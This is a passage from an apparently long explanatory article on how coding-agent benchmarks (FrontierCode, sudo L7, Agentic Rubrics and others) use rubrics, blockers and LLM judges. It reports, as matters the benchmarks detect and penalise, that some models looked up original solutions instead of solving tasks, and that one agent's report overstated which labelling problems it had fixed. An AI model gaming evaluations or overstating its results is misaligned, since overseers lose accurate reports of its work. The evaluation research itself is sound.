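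The announcement says the figure comes from an analysis of agents' trajectories, but it doesn't give the number of trajectories or explain how Cognition decided which verdicts were wrong. Cognition was also comparing its own benchmark with a competitor's, and it sells a coding agent and trains models. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) advertised its latest model with a FrontierCode 1.1 score within a point of Claude Fable 5.1's.

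This conflict of interest doesn't mean that the benchmark favours Cognition's products. Among the eight models Cognition compared, its own SWE-2 ranked third on version 1.1 but sixth on version 2.0. The drop counts against Cognition having designed the new version to favour SWE-2, though it could also mean that the company had tuned the model to the older version.

FrontierCode plausibly has a lower error rate than SWE-Bench Pro. OpenAI judged about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's public tasks to be broken, so careful manual review could well greatly reduce errors. The exact 81% figure has much weaker support. It is also out of date, since the June comparison predates both FrontierCode 2.0 and the second version of SWE-Bench Pro, which Scale Labs announced in September 2026.

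### What outsiders can check

Cognition keeps FrontierCode's tasks private so that models don't learn them in training. It published the `LOG_WARNING()` example and lets model developers have their models evaluated, but outsiders can't measure the benchmark's error rate from either. The maintainers who praise FrontierCode in the announcement helped create it. Epoch AI's scores for FrontierCode 1.1 come from Cognition's leaderboard data, so they are not an independent replication.

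Privacy doesn't fully prevent cheating either, because the projects themselves are public. Version 1.1 therefore gives a zero to runs that Cognition flags for unfair internet use.

SWE Atlas, by contrast, has public tasks, evaluation software and judge prompts, so anyone can rerun the checks and dispute a criterion. But agents can also exploit public material. Scale Labs had to change the test-writing dataset in July 2026 after newer models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, began looking up the original projects' solutions.

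Cognition could allow an independent check without publishing its tasks. An outside group could give FrontierCode's accepted and rejected patches to maintainers who hadn't written the rubrics and didn't know the verdicts, much as METR did for SWE-bench Verified. If the maintainers judged 10 of 200 accepted patches unmergeable, the estimated share of unmergeable patches among those accepted would be 5%, with a 95% interval of about 3% to 9%. Each patch would need more than one reviewer, unlike in METR's study.

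## How criteria combine into a verdict: blockers and weights

A benchmark has to combine the results for each criterion into one verdict. The choice of rule matters most for a patch that does almost everything well and one important thing badly. In a plain weighted average, the patch's strengths make up for most of the failure, but if the failed criterion is a blocker, the patch fails regardless of how well it does on the others.

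### FrontierCode's rule

A patch that fails any blocker in FrontierCode gets zero. Any other patch gets what Lu and colleagues call a weighted aggregate of the rubric items it passes. They don't give a formula, but scores run from 0 to 100%, so the aggregate is presumably a weighted average. Let $w_i$ be the weight of criterion $i$, let $m_i$ be 1 if the patch meets it and 0 if not, and let $B$ be the set of blockers. The score is then

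$$S = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } m_i = 0 \text{ for any } i \in B \\[4pt] \dfrac{\sum_i w_i m_i}{\sum_i w_i} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Suppose a project needs a function that removes repeated items from lists of up to 100,000 entries, and its maintainer writes this invented rubric with a total weight of 10:

| Criterion | Type | Weight | Patch A | Patch B | Patch C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
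| Returns the right results | Blocker | 4 | Met | Met | Met |
| Breaks nothing else | Blocker | 2 | Met | Met | Met |
| Handles 100,000 items within a second | Blocker | 1 | Met | Failed | Met |
| Has readable names | Non-blocker | 1 | Met | Met | Met |
| Has documentation | Non-blocker | 1 | Met | Met | Failed |
| Has type hints | Non-blocker | 1 | Met | Met | Failed |

Patch B is a tidy version of the quadratic function from the first section, and patch C is fast but undocumented. A plain weighted average gives B 0.9 and C 0.8, so B ranks higher even though it takes 50 seconds on a long list. FrontierCode's rule gives B zero and leaves C at 0.8. Ranking C first makes more sense for this project, since someone could add its documentation and type hints in a few minutes.

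The maintainer could also rank B below C by giving speed a higher weight. To guarantee that no slow patch outscores one that meets all the blockers, that weight would have to be above 3, the total weight of the non-blockers. With a weight of 4, B would still score 9/13, or 0.69. A model that wrote only patches like B would score 69% even though the project could use none of them.

### Pass rate and score

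Lu and colleagues report two results for each model. The pass rate is the share of patches that meet every blocker, and the score also reflects how many non-blockers those patches meet. The two are related by

$$\text{average score} = \text{pass rate} \times \text{average score of the passing patches}$$

A model that passes half the time and averages 0.8 on its passing patches scores 40%, the same as a model that passes 40% of the time with flawless patches. The scores are equal even though the first model is more useful to a developer who doesn't mind tidying up and the second to one who wants to merge without edits.

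How much information the score adds beyond the pass rate depends on how the maintainer divides the weight between blockers and other criteria. Blockers count towards the total, so in the example every passing patch scores at least 0.7 and every other patch scores zero. The score then mostly repeats the pass rate. Style can matter much only if the non-blockers have a large share of the weight. For a mediocre but acceptable solution to score 30%, the blockers can have at most 30% of the weight.

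Some benchmarks apply a threshold to a rubric instead. SWE Atlas includes 124 tasks in which an agent answers questions about how a program works. Raghavendra and colleagues count an answer as passing at a rubric threshold of 1.0, which presumably means it must meet every item. The table shows how the three patches would do under different rules.

| Rule | Patch A | Patch B | Patch C |
|---|---|---|---|
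| Weighted average | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| FrontierCode's score | 1.0 | 0 | 0.8 |
| FrontierCode's pass rule | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Average of at least 0.85 | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| Every item met | Pass | Fail | Fail |

A threshold of 0.85 accepts the slow patch and rejects the undocumented one, so it can't replace blockers. A threshold of 1.0 makes every item a blocker. That may suit a question whose answer is wrong if any fact is missing, but it would stop the maintainer from listing items that are only nice to have.

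### What blocks an attempt in sudo L7

*sudo L7* (2026), by Heiner, Niebres and colleagues at the data company Surge AI, describes a benchmark of 60 software engineering tasks. L7 is a job grade for staff engineers, who often have to work out what a vague request requires. Engineers at that level or above wrote the tasks, 38 of which are set in private production codebases. A request may be as short as "Make this faster", and the best response is sometimes a review or an explanation with no code. A language model reads the agent's transcript and final report as well as its changes, then marks each criterion as pass, partial or fail.

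The tasks have 1,287 criteria, with a median of 22 per task. Of these, 69 are crux criteria, which state the point of the task. Missing any of the 305 critical criteria ruins the work, and missing any of the 632 major ones might. Another 191 are minor, and the remaining 90 are extra credit and have no severity.

An attempt passes only if it fully meets every crux and critical criterion. There are 374 of these blockers, about six per task, which Heiner and colleagues call gating criteria. Nothing else affects the pass rate, so an attempt could miss all its major criteria and still pass. The benchmark also produces a severity-weighted reward with partial credit, but the public leaderboard doesn't use it.

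The grading model doesn't receive the severities, so it can't grade a criterion more leniently because failing it would fail the whole attempt. Keeping severities separate from verdicts also lets researchers apply a different rule to the stored verdicts without regrading.

Of the 374 gating criteria, 203 (54%) have no functional-correctness tag. The table shows how often each kind of criterion can reject an attempt. The rows overlap because a criterion can have several tags.

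| Dimension | Criteria | Gating | Share that gates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functional correctness | 391 | 171 | 44% |
| Engineering craft (design, maintainability, security) | 271 | 53 | 20% |
| Verification (whether the agent checked its work) | 255 | 58 | 23% |
| Thought partnership (questioning assumptions, raising risks) | 182 | 51 | 28% |
| Communication | 160 | 35 | 22% |
| Practical judgment (reuse, avoiding needless complexity) | 106 | 14 | 13% |
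| Persistence | 104 | 22 | 21% |
| Truthful reporting | 90 | 66 | 73% |

Most of that 54% isn't about code quality either. Of the 203 criteria, 179 are at least partly about how the agent checked its work, followed through, or dealt with the user. The other 24, about 6% of the gating criteria, are purely about craft or practical judgment. The engineers who wrote the rubrics often made a false claim a reason for rejection, but usually treated poor design as a lesser fault.

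The 54% is also a share of criteria, not of failures, and a criterion that every agent meets never causes a rejection. The 179 criteria appear in 55 of the 60 tasks, so working code can fail on behaviour in almost any task, but Heiner and colleagues don't report how often it does.

A weighted average might have missed the problem in one case. A user of a charity app asked for a way to split donations between organisations. Claude Opus 5.5 built a new interface and database structure, with 267 passing tests and four passing browser tests. But the app already had this feature, and the agent had seen its code. The rubric rewards an agent for pointing to the existing feature and asking what the user needs. A rubric that mostly added up points for working, tested code would have given Opus a good mark, even though it left the app with two systems that do the same job.

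The reporting criteria can be harsher. In another task, the agent had to make the fraud labels in a training dataset trustworthy. Claude Opus 5.5 repaired more than Claude Sonnet 5.5 did, but it failed because its report opened by claiming that it had fixed the labelling when known problems remained. Sonnet described the one bug it had fixed, the checks it had added and what it couldn't repair without the real data. Heiner and colleagues defend this strictness by comparing such a report to a colleague's overstated claim, which makes a reviewer doubt everything else. The strictness is partly justified, because a user who believed the report might train a fraud detector on bad labels. Still, a developer who looked only at the code could reasonably prefer Opus's patch.

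In one task, the user asks for a typo fix in a configuration file, and the rubric checks whether the agent warns that deploying the fix could replace a load balancer, the component that distributes traffic between servers. An agent could pass blockers of this kind by warning about everything, so the benchmark also includes tasks like the donation request, where the best response is to do less. Only results for each type of task would show whether the two are well balanced.

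### Working code that fails a blocker

FrontierCode's jsonschema task has a more debatable blocker, which requires every line of a warning to go through the new `LOG_WARNING()` function. The function returns the output stream, so the caller can attach several lines to one call. Here is a simplified version of what the rubric accepts and what Claude Opus 4.8 wrote instead:

```cpp
// Accepted
LOG_WARNING() << "This command removes identifiers.\n"
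              << "Other files may depend on them.\n";

// Rejected
LOG_WARNING() << "This command removes identifiers.\n";
std::cerr << "Other files may depend on them.\n";
```

The second version prints the same text but gets zero, the same as a patch that doesn't compile.

The case for rejecting the patch rests on the task's purpose. The description first asks the agent to encapsulate all warning logs, which would give the project a single place to control them, and the rejected version lets part of a warning bypass that place. Much of the work is structural, so a patch that gets the structure wrong has arguably left the job unfinished, like a refactor that keeps the old code, and should lose more than a few points for style.

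On the other hand, the program works, and the harm arises only if someone later redirects `LOG_WARNING()`. A reviewer could request the correction in one sentence, and the agent could make it in seconds. Lu and colleagues list code style and readability as typical non-blockers, and they call the accepted form idiomatic, which sounds like a point of style. The ambiguity in the task description also makes an outright rejection harder to justify.

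Heiner and colleagues published an example criterion for sudo L7 that avoids this kind of dispute. In an invented task, a user wants a program to acknowledge incoming messages even when it failed to process them, so that the senders stop retrying. The criterion requires the agent either to ensure that failed messages aren't lost or to warn the user that they could be. The grader must accept any design that does this. An equivalent criterion for jsonschema would require that redirecting `LOG_WARNING()` redirects every warning in full. The patch from Opus 4.8 would still fail, as would any other patch with the same weakness, but an unusual solution that kept the message together would pass. The evaluator could test this by redirecting the function and comparing the output.

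This maintainer may be right to insist on the criterion, though another might not. Either way, the zero is a poor guide to how close the agent came to passing. FrontierCode could show this by reporting how many patches failed exactly one blocker.

### How blockers multiply mistakes

Every blocker is another chance to reject a good patch by mistake. If each of $n$ blockers wrongly rejects a share $e$ of good patches, and the mistakes are independent, the share that the whole rubric rejects is

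$$1 - (1-e)^n$$

With ten blockers and a 2% error rate on each, the chance of wrongly failing a good patch is $1 - 0.98^{10}$, or about 18%. A model that wrote only good patches would therefore pass about 82% of the time. If the same ten criteria were equally weighted non-blockers, the errors would lower that model's score by only 2% on average.

The 18% is close to the worst case of 20%, which occurs if no good patch fails more than one blocker. If the same good patches fail all ten, the total is only 2%. In practice, the blockers' mistakes probably overlap to some extent, because a patch with an unusual design might fail a hidden test, a file limit and a judge's idea of good style all at once.

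To keep the total below 5%, ten independent blockers would each need an error rate of about 0.5%, which is very hard to confirm. A blocker that accepts all of $k$ different good solutions could still plausibly have an error rate as high as $3/k$, so an author would need about 600 solutions to rule out a rate above 0.5%. Each FrontierCode author writes one alternative solution, which is little evidence about any single blocker. Pooling the tasks would be more informative. If an independent programmer wrote a new solution for each of 150 tasks and all of them passed, the rubrics would probably be rejecting fewer than 2% of good patches on average.

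Adding blockers also catches more bad patches. If three independent checks each miss half of the patches with a certain fault, together they miss an eighth. But this works only if the checks look for the same fault. Ten correctness tests won't catch a patch whose only problem is poor readability, though each might reject a good patch. Blockers are therefore best reserved for faults that would stop a merge and that the verifier can detect reliably. If a fault would stop a merge but the verifier can't detect it reliably, the criterion might be better as a heavily weighted non-blocker, with a person reviewing the patches that fail it. Runtime limits need particular care because measurements vary from run to run.

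### FrontierCode's results

Cognition launched FrontierCode on June 8, 2026, with three nested sets of tasks. Extended had all 150 tasks, Main had the 100 hardest, and Diamond had the 50 hardest. Each model attempted every task five times at each of its reasoning efforts, the settings that control how much it thinks before answering. Lu and colleagues averaged the five results and reported each model's score at its best-scoring effort. This slightly inflates every model's score, especially for models with many settings, because the highest of several noisy averages tends to be too high.

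Claude Opus 4.8 led with 13.4% on Diamond, 34.3% on Main and 51.8% on Extended. GPT-5.5 scored 6.3% on Diamond, though it used as little as a quarter of the tokens, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 4.7%. The best open-source model, Kimi K2.6, scored 3.8% on Diamond, 16% on Main and 37% on Extended.

The sets are nested, so subtraction gives the scores on the easier tasks. If each model's best effort was the same for all three sets, Opus 4.8 scored about 87% on the 50 easiest tasks and Kimi K2.6 about 79%. On the middle 50, they scored about 55% and 28%. Kimi K2.6, the open model, was nearly as good at the easy tasks but fell behind on the rest. The low Diamond scores featured in the launch therefore cover only the hardest tasks and don't mean that models usually failed to write mergeable code.

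Cognition replaced version 1.1 with FrontierCode 2.0 on October 27, 2026. The table shows the scores on both versions as of that date, each at the model's best reasoning effort. Cognition's comparison doesn't list those effort levels. The last column shows pass rates from the sudo L7 leaderboard of November 13, 2026, where each model ran at the highest effort available.

| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 | sudo L7 |
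|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 46.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 31.1% |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% | – |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 12.2% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | 16.1% |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% | 16.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | 12.2% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43.9% | 19.3% | – |

It is hard to say how much models improved between June and October. According to Epoch AI, version 1.1 has a Main and an Extended set, but Cognition doesn't specify in its comparison which one the scores cover. The best score rose by about 20 points if they cover Main, but by less than three if they cover Extended. Version 1.1 also gives a zero for unfair internet use, which makes the comparison harder. The models run in different scaffolds too, such as Claude Code, Codex and Cognition's own Devin, so each score reflects both the model and its scaffold.

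The eight models' scores span 11 points on version 1.1 and 28 points on version 2.0. Cognition gave the new tasks 43% more blockers, but that alone probably doesn't explain the wider range. If blockers were independent and equally hard, and the score were the pass rate, a model that scored $s$ on version 1.1 would score $s^{1.43}$ on version 2.0. Claude Opus 5.5 would fall to about 42% and Kimi K3 to about 31%, so the range would still be 11 points. Opus did slightly better than that estimate, and Kimi K3 did much worse. The new blockers are probably harder on average, and the tasks are larger, with reference solutions that change 89% more lines.

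GPT-6 Astra is less than three points behind Claude Opus 5.5 on FrontierCode 2.0 but 15 points behind on sudo L7. This could mean that Astra writes patches of similar quality but is worse at questioning requests or reporting its work accurately, though the evidence is thin. Sudo L7 has only 60 tasks, and a model's three attempts at each are not independent, so Heiner and colleagues give two margins of error. For these two models, the 15-point gap is larger than the optimistic margin of about 10 points but smaller than the conservative one of about 17. The two benchmarks also use different tasks, and each sudo L7 task began with a failure by some frontier model, which could disadvantage models that share that weakness.

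## How far LLM judges and generated rubrics can be trusted

FrontierCode's maintainers write their rubrics by hand. In Raghavendra and colleagues' Agentic Rubrics system, a language model writes a rubric for about 25 cents, and an LLM judge applies it to a patch for less than a cent. The score can be wrong because the rubric has the wrong criteria or because the judge misapplies the right ones.

A working patch can fail a rubric because a criterion is too strict or because the judge misreads the patch, and a better judge would help only with the second problem. In the `kernS` bug, for example, SymPy used a variable before giving it a value. If a criterion requires the patch to set the variable on the function's first line, a working patch that sets it further down will fail, however carefully the judge reads it. If the criterion only requires the variable to have a value before use, the judge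 can still wrongly fail the patch by overlooking the line that sets it.

### An agent that writes the rubric

Agentic Rubrics, published in January 2026, starts with an agent running Claude Sonnet 4.5. It gets the issue text and a copy of the repository from before the fix, and has 30 turns to search the code and write a list of criteria. It can't see the hidden tests, the reference patch or the project's history. The criteria have weights from 1 (nice to have) to 3 (must have) and fall into four groups:

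- File change: the edits are small and in the right place.
- Spec alignment: the patch does what the issue asks.
- Integrity: the patch avoids cheating and collateral damage, such as weakened tests.
- Runtime: the code looks as if it would behave correctly when run.

GPT-5 then reads the issue, the criteria and one patch, and marks each criterion as met or not. The score is the weighted share of criteria met, and no criterion acts as a blocker. Because the judge never runs the patch, the evaluator doesn't have to install the project at this stage.

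A model writes more specific criteria when it can explore the repository. For a bug in SymPy's parser, Claude, working from the issue alone, wrote a criterion that required the patch to target the code for relational operators. After reading the code, Claude instead required the patch to add a method called `visit_Compare` to a particular class. A judge can check the second criterion almost mechanically, which reduces its errors, but the criterion also fails any patch that handles the comparison somewhere else, even if the patch is correct.

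### Choosing among 16 attempts

Raghavendra and colleagues ran their selection experiment with Qwen3-32B as well as Qwen3-Coder, and compared several other ways of choosing patches. The table shows the share of SWE-bench Verified tasks that the chosen patches resolved. The row for rubrics without repository access comes from subtracting the reported losses of 4.0 and 1.4 points.

| How the patch was chosen | Patches by Qwen3-32B | Patches by Qwen3-Coder |
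|---|---|---|
| At random | 22.6% | 39.6% |
| Most similar to the other 15 | 33.2% | 47.6% |
| Tests written by Claude | 33.6% | 49.0% |
| Similarity to a patch written by Claude | 35.0% | 49.6% |
| LLM judge without a rubric | 37.1% | 50.2% |
| Rubric written without repository access | 36.6% | 52.8% |
| Rubric written with repository access | 40.6% | 54.2% |
| Hidden tests (the upper limit) | 51.4% | 65.6% |

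The full rubric did best with both models, but a judge with no rubric achieved 73–81% of its improvement over random choice. For Qwen3-32B, a rubric written without access to the repository was no better than no rubric. The benefit of repository access is also uncertain for Qwen3-Coder, because the 1.4-point gain amounts to only seven tasks.

Claude Sonnet 4.5, which wrote the rubrics, is a much stronger programmer than either model that wrote the patches, and the rubrics' usefulness seems to depend on this. When Qwen3-Coder wrote the rubrics for its own patches, the patches chosen with them resolved only about 45% of the tasks, fewer than when the patch most similar to the others was chosen. Someone grading the best available model has no stronger model to write the rubrics.

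### What an AUC of 0.886 means

Raghavendra and colleagues also compared the scores with the hidden tests' verdicts, using a measure called ROC-AUC, or AUC for short. It is the probability that a randomly chosen passing patch has a higher score than a randomly chosen failing one, with ties counting as half. If the $m$ passing patches have scores $s_i$ and the $n$ failing patches have scores $t_j$, then

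$$\text{AUC} = \frac{1}{mn}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\left(\mathbf{1}[s_i > t_j] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbf{1}[s_i = t_j]\right)$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if not. Suppose two passing patches score 0.9 and 0.6, and two failing ones score 0.7 and 0.3. The passing patch has the higher score in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. Random scores would give 0.5 on average, and perfect separation gives 1.

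The rubrics achieved an AUC of 0.886 on Qwen3-32B's patches. This figure seems to pool all the tasks, so it often compares a passing patch for an easy task with a failing patch for a hard one. A developer choosing between attempts at the same task needs the AUC within each task, which could well be lower.

### Objections to patches that pass

The rubrics sometimes disagree with the tests. In one task from the plotting library matplotlib, saving a figure with a small inset plot could crash the program. Qwen3-32B's patch stopped the crash by returning a box of zero size. The patch passed the tests, but it made the layout code ignore the inset, so the inset was no longer placed correctly in the saved figure. The rubric required the patch to preserve the inset's size and position, which a maintainer would presumably want too. It also required the patch to set a specific attribute before a specific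 function call, though another correct fix might not need to.

Raghavendra and colleagues had GPT-5 assess the rubrics' verdicts on 100 tasks. Where a patch passed the tests but scored below 0.7 on the rubric, GPT-5 considered 54% of the failed criteria useful, mostly because the patch had missed the root cause or an edge case. It considered the other 46% unhelpful, for example because they were redundant or demanded one particular implementation.

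That is a poor record for a blocker, and the true record may be worse because GPT-5 was reviewing its own verdicts, although it had the reference patch and hidden tests the second time.

### The November 2026 study

In *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents*, Gerek, Zahorulko and colleagues at Faros AI (2026) used similar rubrics to score patches rather than choose among them. They told the rubric-writing agent, now running Claude Sonnet 4.6, to use only criteria that any correct implementation could meet. The judge, GPT-5.4, didn't see the criteria's weights. The rubrics had a median of 10 criteria, and they were used to score 7,291 patches by 15 systems on SWE-bench Verified.

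Across the 400 tasks with both passing and failing patches, the AUC calculated within each task averaged 0.826. The rubric scored every passing patch above every failing one in 27% of these tasks and did no better than chance in 9%. Passing patches scored 0.836 on average and failing ones 0.513, but 17.9% of the failing patches scored at least as high as the average passing one.

Repeated runs suggest that the choice of criteria affects the score far more than the judge's inconsistency does. When the judge applied the same rubric to the same patch five times, the scores had a standard deviation of 0.020. When the agent wrote three separate rubrics for the same task, the standard deviation was 0.081, four times as large. A difference of 0.1 between two patches scored with different rubrics is therefore weak evidence that one is better.

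A consistent judge can still be wrong. In one Django task, four patches made only the same one-line change to the default file permissions, but three scored 0.76 and one scored 0.24. In an astropy task, a patch scored 0.943 even though a badly indented line stopped the code from loading. A quick syntax check would have caught the error.

The criteria have faults as well. The projects' own reference patches scored 0.814 on average, and 11.8% of them met every criterion. A benchmark that required a perfect score would reject 88% of the human solutions, compared with the 32% that METR's maintainers turned down. Gerek and colleagues point out that a reference patch can lose points because the criterion is unnecessary, the patch has a real shortcoming or the judge made a mistake, but the scores alone don't show which of these happened.

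A flawed patch can also get a low score for mostly wrong reasons. For a Django issue about database grouping, one patch passed the tests but broke a case in which the user asks for an explicit order. The rubric had a criterion for this case, and the judge correctly marked it unmet. But the patch scored only 0.083, and it lost most of its points on other criteria. Some required the reference patch's method, and on others the judge wrongly said the patch had broken behaviour that it preserved.

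Gerek and colleagues list what their study does and doesn't support:

| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| Scores repeat when the judge uses the same rubric | Supported |
| Passing patches score above failing ones for the same task | Supported |
| Ranking systems by their failing patches agrees with ranking them by tasks resolved | Supported for 15 systems on one benchmark |
| The results don't depend on models remembering the reference solution | Partly supported |
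| The criteria are legitimate and complete, and the verdicts are correct | Partly supported, by individual cases |
| Scores measure how far a patch meets the requirements, beyond agreement with tests | Not established |
| Results hold for other languages, benchmarks and models | Not established |
| A patch builds and runs | Not assessed |

Gerek and colleagues ranked the 15 systems using only the rubric scores of patches that had failed the tests. The order was almost the same as when they ranked the systems by tasks resolved (a rank correlation of 0.968, where 1 means identical order). They take this as a sign that the rubric can distinguish between systems even among patches that all score zero on the tests.

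When better systems fail, their patches may well come closer to a solution. Failing patches that passed some of the target tests scored 0.719 on average, compared with 0.474 for those that passed none. But 83% of the failing patches passed none, and for these the tests provide no evidence that any patch was closer to a solution than another.

Style is another possible explanation. Faros AI's *The effort halo* describes an audit of the rubric-based judge in the company's own coding evaluations. The judge gave higher scores to certain coding styles whether or not the code worked. If stronger systems tend to write in those styles, their failing patches would score higher than those of weaker systems, even if the patches were no closer to working.

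The rubric is also least informative for the best systems. Passing patches scored on average 0.480 higher than failing ones for the weakest of the 15 systems, but only 0.062 higher for the strongest. Faulty tests may have rejected some correct patches from the strongest system, but the scores would still be little help to a developer choosing among its attempts.

### Judges and developers prefer different code

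Tests can't show which of two working solutions a developer would prefer. *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (Mittal, Shar and colleagues, 2026) checks LLM judges against choices that developers made while working. Its framework, TRACE, covers completing code in an editor, editing code on request and answering programming questions in a chat, with about 500 examples of each. In each example, a developer chose between two models' answers.

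Thirteen judges saw the same pairs, most of them in both orders, and many changed their answer when the order changed. Claude Sonnet 4, the best judge for completions, did so on about 18% of pairs, assuming the overall accuracy figures count a changed answer as wrong. When its choice stayed the same, the best judge agreed with the developer 68% of the time for completions, 67% for chat and 56% for edits, compared with 50% for guessing.

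Human annotators predicted the developers' choices better than the LLM judges did, but the size of the gap is uncertain. On 30 examples per setting, the annotators' majority vote matched the original developer's choice 83% of the time for completions, 67% for edits and 70% for chat. Mittal and colleagues put these results 12 to 23 percentage points above the best judge. For chat, that comparison seems to count judges' changed answers as errors. When only consistent answers are counted, the best judge was less than three points behind the annotators. The annotators' chat result, 21 out of 30, is also compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 52% to 83%.

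To explain the disagreements, the researchers had a language model mark which answer in each pair was better on qualities such as clarity or error handling. They then fitted one statistical model to the developers' choices and one to each judge's, and compared how much weight each gave to each quality. Eight of the qualities had significantly different weights:

- In chat, judges favoured longer explanations of the code, while developers preferred shorter ones. Judges also gave too little weight to detail specific to the user's problem.
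- In completions, judges gave too much weight to functional logic and too little to clarity. In one example, the developer chose a version that spelled out the starting case of a loop, but five of the eight judges with a consistent answer preferred the more minimal version.
- In edits, judges again undervalued clarity.

These results don't apply directly to rubrics. The judges were choosing an overall winner, which depends more on taste than deciding whether a patch calls an existing function. The judges were also models from 2025 or earlier, and a developer's quick choice between two completions isn't always right. The biases matter most for criteria such as "the code is readable", where the judge has to set its own standard.

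### A rubric that had to be rewritten for the judge

A model may apply even a detailed human rubric differently than people do. *Trace2Eval* (Shi, Jie and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 129 tasks built from real requests to coding agents. Experts defined 11 qualities, from whether the code runs to how well the interface presents information, and described what earns 0, 1 or 2 points on each. The researchers refined these descriptions until human annotators largely agreed with one another. Two people then scored each result independently, and a third reviewed their reasons and set the reference score.

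With the same rubric, the judge's scores didn't match the human scores closely enough. Over several rounds, the researchers rewrote the judge's scoring instructions to specify the evidence it needed and the boundaries between grades, but kept the qualities, their weights and the human reference scores fixed. The criteria had already worked for people, so the problem was how the judge applied them. Even a benchmark with careful criteria written by experts, such as FrontierCode, needs a separate check of how a model applies them.

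After the rewriting, the judge and the human reference agreed 93.0% of the time on whether a result deserved more than zero points. Human annotators agreed 92.9% of the time. But such a high figure may not mean much if nearly every result deserves some points. Cohen's kappa, which Shi and colleagues also use, corrects for this by comparing the observed agreement $p_o$ with the agreement $p_e$ expected by chance:

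$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Suppose both the judge and the reference gave points to 95% of results. They would agree $0.95^2 + 0.05^2 = 90.5\%$ of the time by chance, so an agreement of 93% would give a kappa of only 0.26. The 95% is hypothetical, but most results in the benchmark did score well. The judge matched human agreement on the exact number of points only for some qualities, and Shi and colleagues acknowledge that its consistency with people needs to improve.

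The researchers also tested the rubric by turning its criticisms into instructions for revising the code. Scores rose by 10 percentage points on average, and by less when the agents only received the original request again. However, the same judge and rubric measured the improvement, so an agent could have raised its score by learning what this judge scores highly. The individual cases are more convincing. In one, an agent replaced a placeholder page with forms and navigation, and the researchers confirmed in a browser that both worked.

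### The circularity of validating rubrics with tests

Developers want rubrics to catch problems that tests miss, but they mostly validate rubrics by checking that the scores agree with test results. This agreement can show that a rubric detects broken code, but not that it detects the duplication, poor structure or missing documentation that lead maintainers to reject working code.

A rubric could rank the passing patches in reverse order of quality without changing its AUC, because AUC only compares passing patches with failing ones. In the earlier example, the passing patches scored 0.9 and 0.6. Suppose the first is clean and the second is messy. Swapping their scores would leave the AUC at 0.75.

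Validating rubric criteria against test results can even count against useful criteria. In Gerek and colleagues' study, the integrity criteria alone predicted test results with an AUC of 0.583, compared with 0.76 to 0.77 for each of the other groups. The integrity criteria cover weakened tests, needless dependencies and unrequested changes to public interfaces, and a patch can avoid all of these and still not fix the bug. Someone who kept only the criteria that predicted test results would drop these first, even though a maintainer would care about them.

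Gerek and colleagues also used test results to tune the instructions for writing rubrics. An automatic search favoured instructions whose rubrics gave passing patches near-perfect scores and failing patches less than a perfect score. The AUC was just as high (0.838) on the 415 tasks that the search hadn't used, so tuning on the same tasks doesn't fully explain the agreement between rubric scores and test results. But the search would have passed on to the rubrics any systematic fault in the tests, such as routinely requiring one particular error message.

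Avoiding this circularity requires evidence that doesn't come from tests. Gerek and colleagues suggest having people rank several patches for the same task by how close each is to finished. Experts would also need to check individual verdicts and list the requirements themselves before seeing the rubric, because reviewing existing criteria can't reveal what is missing. An earlier study by Sherry Shi and colleagues, which Gerek and colleagues cite, suggests that such reviews help. Its judge agreed more with people when it used a rubric that developers had revised than when it used a generated one, though the people were also using the revised rubric.

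METR's blind review contains much of the data needed to test whether generated rubrics predict what maintainers accept. A researcher could use generated rubrics to score its 265 AI patches that passed the tests, then calculate the AUC for accepted against rejected patches. An AUC near 0.5 would mean that the rubrics added nothing to the tests in predicting acceptance. Repeating the calculation for a judge without a rubric would show whether the rubrics improved the judge's predictions.

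Deliberate changes to a patch could then show whether a wrong score comes from the criteria or from the judge. A programmer could take a patch that maintainers had accepted and replace a call to an existing function with a copy of its code, so that the tests still passed. The rubric would be at fault if it had no criterion on duplication, and the judge would be at fault if it marked such a criterion as met. A second version with only the variable names changed should get the same score as the original.

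## How code performance is measured in benchmarks

An evaluator can run a patch and time it, while an LLM judge that only reads the patch can at most flag it as possibly slow. Test suites rarely expose slow patches, even though they run the code.

### Why ordinary tests miss slow code

Most tests use small inputs because developers want to run them often. *SWE-Perf* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found an average of more than 220,000 test cases in each version of xarray, a library for labelled arrays. Running them all could take over an hour on one processor core, or roughly 16 milliseconds per test. A test that short is unlikely to use an input as large as the 100,000 different numbers that made the quadratic function in the first section noticeably slow.

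Time limits don't catch much slow code, because they are usually meant to stop programs that hang. If a test normally takes 10 milliseconds and the limit is a minute, code that is 5,000 times slower still passes. Tools such as pytest can record how long each test takes, but SWE-bench doesn't use those times.

SWE-bench also leaves out pure optimisations, because they rarely make a failing test pass. Ma, Hashemi and colleagues (*SWE-FFICIENCY*, 2026) searched SWE-bench for words such as "speedup" and "faster" and read 50 of the 581 matching tasks. All 50 introduced new behaviour.

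The first benchmarks to measure the speed of model-written code used short, self-contained programs. As Kadam describes them, EffiBench (2024) compared solutions to exercises from the website LeetCode with human-written ones, and GPT-4's took 3.12 times as long on average. Mercury (2024) added a score that combines correctness with speed, so a passing solution scores higher if its runtime ranks better. EvalPerf (2024) added inputs designed to require a lot of computation, and its results suggested that making a model larger doesn't reliably make its code faster. None of the three required a model to find the slow part of a large existing program.

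### Where the tasks and workloads come from

GSO, SWE-Perf and SWE-fficiency extend performance measurement to whole repositories. In all three, the agent starts with a project as it was before a human developer sped it up, and has to write its own optimisation. They differ mainly in where the workload comes from.

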